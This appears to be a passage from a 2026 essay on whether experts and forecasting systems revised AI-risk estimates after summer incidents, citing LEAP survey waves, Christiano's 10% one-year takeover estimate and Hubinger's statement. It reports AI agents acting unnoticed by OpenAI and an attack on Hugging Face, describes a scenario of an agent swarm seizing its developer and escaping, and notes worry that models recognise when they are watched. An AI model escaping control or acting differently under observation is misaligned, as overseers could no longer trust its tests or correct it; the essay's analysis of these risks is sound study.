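The ideal test would be to ask the same people the same question before and after the break-ins. LEAP can do this. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how Wave 8 repeated a question from the first wave for the first time, about AI's effect on society by 2040. But *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes Wave 10, the next survey after Wave 9, which asked only about benefits, such as longer lives and faster growth, and not about catastrophe. Wave 10 also closed on 7 July, the day before OpenAI began the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In September, when the institute compared AIRO's forecasts with those of human experts, it still used the experts' figures from Wave 9.

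AIRO can't show whether the incidents changed the models' forecasts, because it launched after the incidents and has no earlier forecasts for comparison. It now runs weekly, so it could show whether the next incident changes the forecasts, provided that the institute separates the incident's effect from the effect of replacing one model with another.

The remaining sources are individuals who have explained their views in public. The most interesting is Paul Christiano, who argued the gradualist side against Yudkowsky in 2021 and recently joined OpenAI's board. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported in September that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November, Patel asked him in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), about the risk of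 an AI takeover within six to twelve months, and he said it looked more like 10% than 1% over the next year.

Christiano gave several reasons:

- On the current path there is perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year.
- If AI rapidly improves AI, developers will quite likely lose control of their systems at some point in the process.
- Slowing down at that point would be difficult, because the companies' security is weak and somebody could steal the systems or the methods for building them.
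- The companies' ways of assessing risk are probably not good enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

None of these is about the damage AI has done so far. The summer's incidents bear most directly on the last, since OpenAI missed several signs of what its agents were doing. They may also have made the danger easier to picture. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, compares Christiano's scenario to a much larger version of the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents takes control of the company that built it and then escapes. But Häggström is alarmed mainly by how fast capabilities are advancing.

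Christiano's 10% estimate already assumes some caution from companies, since he said the risk would be significantly higher if they went ahead at full speed. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises him as giving a 50% chance of disaster in that case.

AIRO's figure for an AI catastrophe within 12 months was 0.01%, a thousand times lower than Christiano's 10% for an AI takeover. The two outcomes differ, because AI could take power without killing a tenth of humanity, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. A year without either outcome would do little to show which estimate is better, because a year without a takeover has a 90% chance if Christiano is right and is almost certain if the true risk is 0.01%. His forecast of superintelligence is easier to test, though he also thinks a year without it is more likely than not.

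An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* describes a change of mind for another reason. The writer had expected language models to mature into a limited and safe technology, as earlier kinds of AI did, but now thinks their limitations won't contain the risk. The writer mainly worries that models increasingly recognise when people are watching them, so future tests will reveal almost nothing about how they would behave unconstrained. Someone with this worry would find a year of good test results less reassuring than before.

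Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, did revise their views because of the incidents themselves, as described earlier.

Some of the other statements that September may not have been changes of mind. After a colleague resigned over the danger, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill everyone at more than 10%, as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports. He may have thought so for years. Like the students in the smoke experiment, a researcher surrounded by calm colleagues might keep a worrying estimate private until somebody else speaks. When many people then speak at once, it looks as though new evidence has persuaded them, even if they have only become more willing to say what they already thought.

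Repeating the Wave 9 questions would avoid this problem, because LEAP has the panel's earlier answers. If the conditional-trees study is a good guide, the experts' forecasts should have changed more than the superforecasters'. Events that summer revealed a lot about what AI agents can do and how badly their aims can go wrong, but caused none of the large-scale deaths that superforecasters said would be most informative.
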